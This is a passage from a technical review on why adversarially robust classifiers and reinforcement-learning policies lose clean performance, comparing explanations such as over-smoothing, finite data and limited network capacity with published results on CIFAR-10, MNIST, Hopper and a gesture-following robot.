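the difference in value between the best and the worst action. In Pong the weight is high when the ball is close to the paddle and low when the position of the paddle hardly matters. This seems sensible, as errors are most expensive where the weight is high. At a fork it could make over-smoothing worse, however. For the car heading for a post, going straight is a disaster, so w(s) is large. The penalty is then strongest at the very place where neighbouring states need opposite actions. The worst-attack critic should counteract this by giving the middle course a low value and by favouring an earlier turn, but the outcome depends on the weights.

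It is uncertain how much WocaR's worst-case term and smoothness penalty each contribute. Liang and colleagues found that WocaR did well on Hopper without the penalty, but did better with it. Andam and colleagues tested each policy against 2,328 learned attackers and measured a lowest return of 596 with the worst-case term alone and 1,151 with an unweighted smoothness penalty added.

In the Atari game BankHeist, with the attack budget raised to three brightness steps per pixel, Liang and colleagues report that ordinary DQN had a clean return of 1308 and a return of 102 under a learned attack. The corresponding returns were 1245 and 489 with the smoothness penalty, 1178 and 508 with RADIAL, and 1220 and 754 with WocaR. WocaR's clean return was 25 points lower than the smoothness penalty's, but its return under attack was 265 points higher. RADIAL had the largest drop in clean return from ordinary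 DQN, 130 points, and was barely more robust than the smoothness penalty.

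## Explanations taken from image classification, 2018 to 2021

The smoothness penalty for policies closely resembles one published a year earlier for image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of several categories. Classifiers, like policies, lose clean performance when trained for robustness. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Ordinary training gave 95.2 per cent accuracy on undisturbed test images and 0.8 per cent under attack, while adversarial training gave 87.3 and 45.8 per cent. Policy researchers took several explanations for this loss of clean accuracy from work on classifiers, and the explanations differ on whether more data or better training could remove it.

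### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable. The correct label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d further features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

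With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2 per cent of the time. Averaging all the weak features shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√d = 0.01, which puts the mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

An adversary with a budget of ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the other label, so their average almost always gives the wrong label. The adversary cannot reverse the sign of x₁ with the same budget, because x₁ is always +1 or −1.

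If p = 0.95, a classifier that relies on x₁ alone has a clean accuracy of only 95 per cent. Raising clean accuracy above that lowers the highest accuracy the classifier can reach under attack. In about 50 of 1,000 undisturbed examples, x₁ is wrong and conflicts with the weak features. A classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy can make only 10 errors, so it can follow x₁ in at most one in five of these conflicts. Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong label in all 1,000 examples, while x₁ is still right in 950. The classifier cannot distinguish these 950 from the undisturbed conflicts, so it again follows x₁ in at most one in five and gets at most 190 right, an accuracy of 19 per cent. In the other 50, x₁ and the weak features are both wrong, and a classifier that tended to contradict both would use up its 10 permitted errors much faster.

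In general, a classifier with a clean error of δ has an accuracy under attack of at most

pδ/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, this bound is 19δ. A classifier with 96 per cent clean accuracy can therefore have at most 76 per cent accuracy under attack. If clean accuracy is 95 per cent, the limit under attack is also 95 per cent.

The loss of clean accuracy comes from an adversary strong enough to make one situation look like another that calls for a different answer. It is not over-smoothing, because the argument places no limit on the classifier's slope, size or number of training examples. It is less clear how closely real images resemble this task. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave them none.

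### Ordinary error and boundary error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided the error under attack into two parts:

error under attack = ordinary error + boundary error.

The ordinary error is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. The boundary error is the share of examples that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so a permitted perturbation can change its answer. The equation is exact because every example that fails under attack belongs to one group or the other.

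Reducing one part of the error can increase the other. In their toy example, the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between consecutive stretches of length ε. The perfect classifier has no ordinary error, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its error under attack is 100 per cent. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an ordinary error of 50 per cent and no boundary, so its error under attack is also 50 per cent.

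Their training method, TRADES, minimises a loss with one term for each part:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′)).

Here f(x) is the network's output and L measures the mismatch between its two arguments. The first term compares the output with the correct label. The second compares the outputs for the original and perturbed images and does not use the label, just as the smoothness penalty for policies does not use the reward. In the toy example, the solution approaches the perfect classifier as the weight 1/λ approaches zero and the constant classifier as the weight grows without limit.

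The effect of the weight on CIFAR-10 follows from their published accuracies for one mid-sized network. All values are percentages of the test images.

| Weight 1/λ | Ordinary error | Boundary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 64.8 | 73.5 |
| 1 | 13.0 | 42.3 | 55.3 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 31.1 | 49.4 |

The first increase in the weight lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18. The second lowers clean accuracy by 5 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 6. On MNIST, changing the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by just 0.25 points, from 99.41 to 99.16 per cent, and raised accuracy under attack from 91.09 to 95.65. The same penalty can therefore reduce clean accuracy very little on one task and much more on another. These figures show the trade-off for one network under one training method, and a different method might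 achieve a better one.

### Room between the classes

Whether a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness is possible depends on how close together the classes lie. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this in four image collections, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs from a subset of the ImageNet categories). For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value.

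| Collection | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Usual budget ε | Training distance as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget, so no permitted perturbation can make two of these images with different labels look the same. The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training examples, which were duplicates with conflicting labels or extremely noisy. Restricted ImageNet needed a similar small correction.

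If the classes are at least 2r apart, a smooth classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust to any perturbation up to r. Yang and colleagues prove this by constructing one. For each class i, define the score

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i)/r,

and choose the class with the lowest score. An image in class y has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. Moving the image by r can change a score by at most 1, so its own class still scores at most 1 and the others at least 1. Any smaller move leaves its own class strictly ahead.

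The scores have a slope of at most 1/r, which is as gentle as the task allows. For two classes, the same construction gives a function that goes from −1 to +1 over a distance of 2r. The inequality used earlier for policies requires a slope of at least Δ/d = 2/(2r) = 1/r to output the correct value for both classes. Smoothness doesn't reduce accuracy here because the function changes in the empty space between the classes.

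Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy in image classification is not inherent. The task of Tsipras and colleagues lacks the separation between classes that Yang and colleagues found in image datasets, because x₁ sometimes disagrees with the label and the normal distributions of the other features overlap. The bound for that task also requires a perturbation budget of at least 2η, enough to cover the whole distance between the two means, whereas the usual budgets for images are well below the separation between classes. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They argue that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, an ordinary network may owe some of its accuracy to fragile features, and will lose that accuracy when robust training prevents it from using them.

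Separation in pixel values is also a weak condition. A distance of 0.212 means only that two images differ by that much in at least one pixel. A collection of images that were all that far apart would pass the test even with random labels. The constructed classifier also depends on every possible member of each class, whereas a network has to infer where those members lie from a limited sample. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that, for one family of separated tasks, the number of examples needed for robust linear classification grows in proportion to the number of features, while the number needed for ordinary classification does not.

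### Where the accuracy goes

Yang and colleagues blame training methods that either fail to make the network smooth near the data or generalise poorly to new images. Their CIFAR-10 results support the second explanation. An adversarially trained network classified 99.84 per cent of its training images correctly, and about 93 per cent under attack. On test images, the figures were 83.51 and 43.51 per cent. A network too smooth to separate the classes should have failed on the training images as well.

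Clean accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with smoothness either. Yang and colleagues estimated each network's slope by searching for the steepest change within the budget around each test image. Adversarial training gave a slope of 26. TRADES, at its highest weight, gave a smoother network, with a slope of 13, and had higher clean accuracy, at 84.46 per cent. A method that penalises gradients had a slope of 29, close to that of adversarial training, but was less accurate both without an attack (80.74 per cent) and under attack (21.32 per cent).

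The results on Restricted ImageNet fit their explanation less well. At the highest weight, TRADES lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on test images, from 93.47 to 88.92 per cent, and by 4.4 points on training images, from 97.72 to 93.34 per cent. Almost all of the loss therefore appeared on the training images too. Over-smoothing would produce this pattern, but so would a network that was too small or a training run that stalled. Raising the weight from 3 to 6 halved the slope and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points without improving accuracy under attack, so at least this increase made the network smoother than robustness to this attack required.

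To improve generalisation, Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. On SVHN, with a TRADES weight of 3, clean accuracy rose from 91.85 to 94.10 per cent and accuracy under attack from 54.37 to 62.41 per cent, while the slope fell by half. Because the network became more accurate as it became smoother, smoothness cannot explain all of its earlier loss of accuracy. Dropout had much less effect on CIFAR-10, where the best clean accuracy among the robust networks was 86.43 per cent, compared with 93.87 per cent for ordinary training.

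### Correct information that makes a prediction worse

Raghunathan and colleagues explain how robust training can harm generalisation even when the true answer is both accurate and robust. Their simplest case is a linear function with three unknown coefficients, θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃. The single training example determines only θ₃. Training selects the solution with the smallest coefficients that fits the data, so it sets θ₁ and θ₂ to zero.

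Suppose the true coefficients are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0. The ordinary solution is then wrong by 1 in the first coefficient and right in the second. If we add a correct training example showing that θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, the smallest solution that fits it is θ₁ = θ₂ = 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 in both. If test inputs have a variance of 1 along the first direction and 10 along the second, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × (1 + 10) = 2.75. The error rises because choosing the smallest solution makes θ₂ wrong, and test inputs vary more along that direction. Another example showing the value of θ₂ would remove the error.

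They give a more visual example, also used in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), in which the true function is a staircase. A straight line through a few points follows the staircase's overall rise well. Robust training adds points just beside the original ones, at the same height, so the fitted curve has to be flat around each of them, as the true function is. The curve that meets this requirement with the least bending misses the overall rise and is badly wrong where data are scarce.

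If this explanation holds for networks, more data should reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 did shrink as the number of labelled images grew. Tsipras and colleagues, however, had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were very few images, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it only as the training set grew. These findings can both be true if the loss first grows with more data and then shrinks. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues (2020) that predicts this pattern for weak adversaries. For adversaries strong enough to change the correct answer, the analysis predicts that the loss remains however much data is added.

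Labelled images are expensive, so Raghunathan and colleagues use robust self-training. An ordinary classifier first labels a large set of unlabelled images. The researchers then robustly train a second network on both the original and the newly labelled images. They prove that, for linear functions without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, the second predictor has no more clean error than the first and attacks do not increase its error.

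On CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, % | Accuracy under attack, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary, with self-training | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial training, with robust self-training | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| TRADES, with robust self-training | 89.7 | 63.1 |
| Smoothness term only on the unlabelled images | 83.2 | 56.5 |

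The extra images recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points of clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, and improved accuracy under attack by 12.7 points. The method in the last row used the same images without their assigned labels and only penalised changes in the network's output around them. Its clean accuracy was slightly below that of TRADES without any extra images. In these results, the extra images improved clean accuracy when the network was also trained to predict their labels, but not when it was trained only to keep its output constant around them.

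### A target that is itself too smooth

The explanation closest to over-smoothing came slightly later. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace the loss of accuracy to the usual definition of robust error, which they call "an overcorrection towards smoothness". Adversarial training compares the network's output at a perturbed input x′ with the correct label probabilities at the original input x. If the true probability of "cat" is 0.5 at x and 0.7 at x′, the training loss penalises a network that correctly outputs 0.7 at x′ for not outputting 0.5. The true probabilities do not minimise this training loss, so even unlimited data and perfect optimisation would give a function flatter than the true one.

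Pang and colleagues propose comparing the output at x′ with the true probabilities at x′. In a one-dimensional example with 60,000 training pairs, a network trained this way came close to the true curve, while one trained with the usual loss learned a different curve. With real images the true probabilities at x′ are unknown, so they minimise an approximation instead. The effect depends on how much the correct answer changes within the perturbation budget. It should be small for clearly separated photographs, which limits how much of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 it can explain.

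Better training has since reduced the loss of clean accuracy on that benchmark but has not removed it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared published robust classifiers with ordinary ones at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. The most robust classifier, from 2024, scored 93.6 per cent on clean images and 75.28 per cent under a standard set of attacks, while the best ordinary classifier scored 99.5 per cent on clean images. Across 96 robust classifiers, clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The leading TRADES network of 2019 had scored 84.92 per cent on clean images and 56.61 per cent under a weaker attack. Much of the loss observed then was therefore avoidable, but whether the rest is avoidable remains open.

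### From labels to actions

A classifier's answer is right or wrong, and every error counts the same. A policy has no list of correct actions to match, so *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) defines the strongest adversary as the one that gives the policy the lowest expected return, not the one that changes its action most often. The bound of Tsipras and colleagues still limits how often a policy can choose the better of two actions when an adversary can make two situations look alike, but it does not measure how much reward the wrong choice loses. For example, if a policy relies on a cue that is right 95 per cent of the time, and each wrong action loses 0.02 in reward, the policy's clean reward falls by only 0.001 per decision on average.

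The boundary error in TRADES means something different for a policy than for an image classifier. A photograph of a cat near the decision boundary still shows a cat, so labeling it a dog is a full error. But where a policy's best action switches from one to another, the two actions are usually about equally good, so confusing them does little harm.

A short calculation shows how far this protects a policy. Suppose the value Q\*(s, a) of every action changes by at most K per unit of change in the state. Show an optimal policy a false state ŝ, at most ε from the true state s. It picks the action that is best at ŝ, where that action is worth at least as much as the one that is best at s. Between ŝ and s, the value of the first action can fall by at most Kε and that of the second can rise by at most Kε. The mistake therefore costs at most

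2Kε,

however abruptly the policy switches. With K = 1 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.1 per decision. Even if the attack succeeds at every step, the total is at most 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 when the discount factor is 0.99.

In such a task, a policy would not need to be smooth to be robust. Yet ordinary Hopper policies lose almost all their return under learned attacks. Either K is very large in some states, such as those just before a fall, or the trained networks react to small perturbations in ways that an optimal policy would not. A smoothness penalty would suit the second case but could hurt performance in the first, where the robot may need to react sharply.

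A policy's errors also affect what happens next. In the decision process of Zhang and colleagues, a wrong action leads to a new true state, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph does not alter the next. An adversary could make the car heading for a post steer left and right in turn. Each change of direction does little harm at first, because the car can still pass on either side, but together they keep it on course for the post. Counting the states near a boundary, as the boundary error does for images, would not capture this combined effect.

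Small errors can grow even without an adversary. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) studies policies trained to copy an expert's recorded actions. It proves that their errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is smooth and the system is stable. If a deviation grows by 10 per cent per step, for example, an initial 0.01 exceeds 1 after 50 steps. A loss of precision from over-smoothing could therefore do much more harm in a policy than in a classifier. It could also do less, because a policy sees the result of each action and can often correct its errors.

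The separation argument of Yang and colleagues is harder to transfer to policies. There is empty space between photographs of cats and dogs, but a robot moves through its states continuously and may have to cross the boundary between two actions. The closest equivalent to their measurement would record how often a good policy comes within ε of such a boundary and how much worse the wrong action is there. Unlike a classifier, which cannot choose its images, a policy can change the result by taking a route that avoids states where a small error is dangerous.

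The finite-data explanation can apply to policies even though a simulator can supply as much experience as computing resources allow. As Huang and colleagues noted in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, a policy gathers its own training examples and so determines which states appear in them. The adversarially trained Hopper policy that fell almost at once collected millions of examples of falling and few of hopping, and running it for longer would mostly have added more falls. An early loss of skill can therefore leave a policy short of the data it needs to regain that skill, which does not happen with a fixed set of photographs.

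Robust self-training suggests a remedy in which an ordinary policy supplies target actions for a large set of recorded states, and a second network learns to reproduce them under perturbation. The targets would stop the second network from drifting towards a constant action, as the assigned labels did on CIFAR-10. However, the second network's small errors would soon take it to states that the first policy had never visited, where its errors could grow exponentially. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* also proves that copying avoids this growth when the expert's recorded states are spread widely enough, so the recordings would have to include states well away from the ordinary policy's usual path.

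## Limited network capacity as an explanation, 2018 to 2025

Image classifier researchers have also argued that a robust network needs more parameters than an ordinary one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two groups of points that a straight line can separate. If every point becomes a small square containing all its permitted perturbations, the line cuts through some of the squares. A boundary that avoids them all has to bend repeatedly, and each bend requires more parameters.

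A policy can also need a larger network to be robust than to choose the best actions. Suppose five states lie at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and their best actions are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A straight line gives the best action at all five. Keeping each best action constant within 0.03 of its state requires a staircase with four steps and eight bends. In a network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that output zero up to a threshold and rise in a straight line above it), each unit can add only one bend, so the staircase needs at least eight units.

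However, a policy with continuous actions may not need the staircase. On the straight line, a perturbation of 0.03 changes the action by only 0.075, which may barely affect performance. The capacity argument is therefore stronger for labels and discrete actions, which must stay exactly the same under perturbation, than for continuous actions such as motor torques.

### Small classifiers that learned nothing

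Mądry and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST's handwritten digits. Their smallest network had a layer of 2 image filters, a layer of 4, and then a layer of 64 units. They doubled these numbers repeatedly and trained each network against projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps while staying within the budget, here 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1.

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) summarise Mądry and colleagues' results by network size. Accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10 to roughly 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters, and reached roughly 95 per cent at around 3 million. A classifier that names the same digit every time gets 10 per cent, and Mądry and colleagues report that the small networks did this after adversarial training, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Greater size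 removed almost all of the loss in clean accuracy. A network with 32 and 64 filters and a layer of 1,024 units reached 98.8 per cent after adversarial training, compared with 99.2 per cent after ordinary training.

The results on CIFAR-10 were less encouraging. Mądry and colleagues made the layers of a standard network ten times wider, which multiplies most of its weights by about 100. The loss under attack fell, but their adversarially trained network was still about 8 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the wide network trained normally.

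Even the MNIST result does not prove that the small networks were unable to represent a robust classifier. A network that always gives the same answer is immune to attack, so training may settle on that solution before it finds a better one, and a larger network may be easier to train. Later work on pruning, which removes weights from a network, supports this possibility. According to *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers with up to about 96 per cent of their weights removed could be more accurate under attack than the full networks.

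In other experiments with classifiers, larger networks were often more robust, but the effect depended on the training and the attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) compared networks from half to twice the normal size. With adversarial training, larger networks were consistently more robust to single-step attacks and, with some exceptions, to attacks that take several steps. Without it, robustness peaked at an intermediate size. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that wider networks resisted gradient-based attacks better but were more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which solves an optimisation problem to find a perturbation. It concludes that capacity does not bring real robustness. This objection is weaker for adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues also attacked theirs using Carlini and Wagner's loss function,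 and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.8 per cent, compared with 45.8 per cent under their own strongest attack.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke proved a general relation between size and smoothness. Suppose a function with p adjustable parameters fits n noisy examples, each with d input numbers. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the labels, and suppose the function's mean squared error is below σ² by a margin τ. It has then fitted some of the noise as well as the underlying pattern. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

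L ≥ (τ/σ) × √(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Solving n equations normally takes about n parameters. Fitting the same data with a slope that stays moderate as the problem grows takes about nd, which is d times as many.

The proof bounds the probability that a single smooth function fits random labels of −1 and +1. It assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that keeps a slowly changing function close to its average at almost every random input. Such a function rarely reaches both −1 and +1, so its chance of fitting all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters of moderate size can represent about eᵖ distinguishable functions, again ignoring logarithms. For a fair chance that one of them fits, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

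About nd parameters are also enough. Placing a smooth bump at each of the n data points takes d numbers for each bump's position and one for its height, or n(d + 1) in total.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. Without the factor τ/σ, the formula gives a slope of about 15 for a network with 200,000 parameters and about 4 for one with 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke point out that digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 independent pixels could. Assuming an effective dimension of 15 to 150, they predict that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters, not far above the sizes that worked for Mądry and colleagues. They call the comparison highly speculative, and the prediction depends heavily on the dimension chosen.

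*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a proof with explicit constants, which Peter did not try to optimise. They include a factor of 1/512, so the guaranteed minimum slope for the network with 3 million parameters is below 0.008. Almost any useful classifier is steeper than that. The law describes how the required network size grows with the data, but it does not give the size that a particular task needs.

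### Where the law does not fit a policy

Bubeck and Sellke's law applies to functions that fit a fixed set of noisy labels with error below the noise level. A policy network has no such labels and is trained to raise the return. If the best action is a simple function of the state, a few parameters can represent it smoothly however long training lasts. The critic is closer to the law's setting because it fits noisy estimates of return, but it is not meant to fit their noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that the law's conclusion no longer follows if training stops when the error reaches the noise level.

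The original theorem also requires independent examples, whereas each state in a robot's run depends on the one before. Peter extends the law to Markov chains and mentions reinforcement learning as a source of such data. The rate stays the same, although slowly mixing chains need more examples. But the extension assumes that the states come from a fixed distribution, and a policy in training keeps changing which states it visits. The extension also assumes that the noise in each label is independent once the states are known. Estimates of return violate this assumption because the returns from two successive steps share most of their future rewards.

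The isoperimetry assumption is also doubtful, because a walking robot repeats a similar cycle of positions and Hopper's observation has only 11 numbers. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption, but Peter reports that the remaining size-dependent bound is proportional to √(n/p). Without the factor d, the bound no longer implies that smoothness requires d times as many parameters.

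Finally, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere, while an attack can use only the slopes near states the policy visits, so a policy can be steep in states the robot never reaches and still be robust. Having as many parameters as the law requires does not guarantee robustness. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) in which one type of network remained fragile however many parameters it had.

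### The size of policy networks

Tests of robust control often use much smaller networks than tests on images do. In their 2026 comparison of eight robust training methods, Andam and colleagues gave every policy two layers of 64 units. For Hopper, which has 11 inputs and three motors, such a network has 5,123 weights and biases. Training took 2 million steps, so nd (steps times inputs) is 22 million, more than 4,000 times the size of the network. Yet several of these policies performed well and kept part of their return under attack, so the law predicts little here.

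All the policies had the same size, so comparing them shows whether a low return was due to the network's size. The table gives RADIAL's clean return and its lowest return under three types of learned attack, with and without the added smoothness penalty.

| Task | RADIAL: clean / attacked | RADIAL with smoothness penalty: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4054 / 4028 | 5272 / 4614 |
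| Walker2d | 3114 / 543 | 4588 / 3977 |
| Hopper | 3487 / 859 | 2877 / 1054 |

On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the second method did better on both measures. The network was therefore large enough for a better policy than RADIAL alone had found, so its size cannot explain why RADIAL alone did worse. On Hopper, higher robustness came with a lower clean return, and none of the eight methods achieved both a clean return above 3,200 and an attacked return above 1,200. Network capacity may therefore matter here, but over-smoothing or a justified response to the adversary would give the same result.

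### What happens when weights are removed

If robust policies need spare capacity, pruning should harm them. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* proves a result that seems to point the other way. For a policy with value V(s) without an attack and W(s) under the strongest adversary, it uses the bound

V(s) − W(s) ≤ α c L̃ ε.

Here α is the constant from the 2020 bound that Andam and colleagues later corrected, and c depends on how random the actions are. L̃ is an upper limit on the network's slope, calculated by multiplying together the overall size of each layer's weights and the steepest slopes of the units. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase any of these sizes, so pruning cannot increase L̃. The result covers policies that draw actions from a Gaussian distribution of fixed spread, or choose among discrete actions with probabilities computed from scores. It assumes that the remaining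 weights stay fixed. Further training can make them larger and raise L̃ again, as the paper acknowledges.

The theorem limits only an upper bound on the damage, so the actual damage can still increase. Suppose two hidden units both output the observation x, and the final layer multiplies one by 3 and the other by −3. These contributions cancel, so the action never changes. Removing the weight of −3 makes the action 3x. L̃ falls from 6 to about 4.2, but the true slope rises from 0 to 3, so an attack that previously had no effect can now change the action.

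The bound is also very loose, like the one from 2020. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a standard deviation of 0.1 for the actions and a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.075, the bound is informative only if L̃ is below about 0.03, a slope so small that the policy hardly reacts to what it observes.

In a version of Bubeck and Sellke's law for networks with only s nonzero weights, s replaces p, apart from a logarithmic factor. Removing three quarters of the weights therefore roughly doubles the slope needed to fit the same noisy data. This is consistent with the pruning theorem, because pruning lowers an upper bound on the slope a network can have but may raise the slope it needs to fit the data.

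The experiments are more informative about capacity. They used PPO with the smoothness penalty, separate policy and critic networks with two layers of 256 units, and five training runs per setting. Pruning began a quarter of the way through training and was gradual. For each method, the paper reports the pruning level with the best average of clean and attacked performance. The table shows the results of pruning the smallest weights and of pruning at random, with returns scaled so that the unpruned robust policy's return is 1.

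| Task | Smallest weights: share removed | Clean | Worst attack | Random weights: share removed | Clean | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30% | 1.00 | 1.63 | 90% | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| Walker2d | 70% | 1.33 | 1.09 | 30% | 1.29 | 1.43 |
| HalfCheetah | 90% | 1.02 | 1.24 | 85% | 0.90 | 1.62 |

The gains under attack are probably overstated, because choosing the best of many pruning levels after only five runs favours lucky results. In the paper's results, the weakest of the five runs under attack, averaged over the attacks, was below the unpruned baseline in seven of the twelve combinations of task and pruning method. For Walker2d with the smallest weights removed, it was only 0.53. The best pruning levels also vary widely between methods. The paper says that robustness on Walker2d collapses once more than half the weights are removed, which does not match the 70 per cent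 in its own table.

Still, a policy short of parameters should not keep its clean return after losing most of them. The full Hopper policy had about 70,000 parameters, and removing 90 per cent leaves roughly 7,000, not many more than the 5,123 in Andam and colleagues' network. This counts against limited capacity as the cause of any loss of clean return in the larger networks, at least on Hopper and HalfCheetah. It does not rule out limited capacity as the cause in networks that are small from the start, because the pruned policies trained at full size for a quarter of the run and kept 256 units in each layer. The choice of which weights to keep can also store information, and Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), as Peter notes, include this information in their parameter count for sparse networks.

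A further comparison on Hopper tests the explanation more directly. If robustness uses up capacity, the smoothness penalty should reduce clean return more as pruning removes more weights. The paper compared pruning with and without the penalty and describes the penalty's effect on clean return as negligible, so in this case there was no noticeable loss for limited capacity to explain.

### An experiment on width and depth

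Neither study varied the width or depth of the policy. An experiment could do so by training ordinary and robust policies with two layers of 32, 64, 256 or 1,024 units, then repeating some runs with four layers. The budget and the weight on the smoothness penalty would stay fixed, but each size would need its own learning rate so that poor tuning was not mistaken for a lack of capacity. The experimenters would test each policy against newly trained attacks and measure its actual slope near the states it visits. They would also have to keep the type of layer the same, since some types restrict what a smooth network can express.

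If limited capacity is why robust policies earn lower clean returns than ordinary ones, the gap should shrink as the networks grow, without a loss of robustness. If the gap stays the same at every size, over-smoothing or the strength of the adversary is a more likely cause. A shrinking gap would still be ambiguous, because larger networks may also be easier to train. Experimenters could separate these two explanations by training a small network to copy the actions of a large robust policy, including its actions under perturbation. If the copy matched the large policy's returns with and without attacks, the small network had enough capacity, and robustness training had failed to find a policy it could represent.

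## Robots and ordinary changes in the scene, 2021 to 2026

Researchers have run parts of this experiment on robots, using networks of several sizes and several kinds of robust training. These networks mostly learn by copying recorded choices, so clean performance is measured as accuracy on new recordings or the share of trials the robot completes, rather than as a return.

### A robot that follows its operator

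In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a wheeled robot that starts and stops on hand gestures and follows its operator from about a metre away. One network classifies camera images as idle, enable or disable. A second maps a laser scan of 541 distances to one of seven movements.

The gesture network went through ordinary adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method, at a budget of one or two brightness steps out of 255. For the second network, Lechner and colleagues generalised the method. Instead of a small ball around each training example, the designer may choose any set of inputs Dᵢ, called a safety domain, and the label zᵢ that the network must give throughout it. Training then minimises

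average loss on the examples + λ × average over the domains of the largest loss in Dᵢ.

At safety level 1, a domain contains every scan in which three neighbouring rays near the middle read less than 20 centimetres and the others read anything up to 3 metres. The network must not drive forward on any of these scans. Level 2 requires only one short ray, and level 3 also lets the other rays read up to 4 metres. Interval bound propagation, like convex relaxation, computes bounds layer by layer, which gives an upper limit on the largest loss. If this limit shows that the network meets the requirement, the network is guaranteed not to drive forward on any scan in the domain.

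Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. A transient error is a single input whose loss is above some threshold while the loss for every other input within a small distance stays below it. For example, one misread camera frame might set a parked robot moving. A systematic error affects every input, as when a network always steers slightly too far left. A conditional error occurs only in one region of inputs, as when a robot follows well in the open but stops in a narrow hallway.

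Their theorem states that safety-domain training tends to produce conditional errors. Training stops only when the largest loss in every domain is at most δ, so the expected loss inside the domains is also at most δ. They assume that the loss on the training examples is at least δ and that the loss on new data is no lower, so the overall expected loss is at least δ. The expected loss outside the domains must therefore be at least δ.

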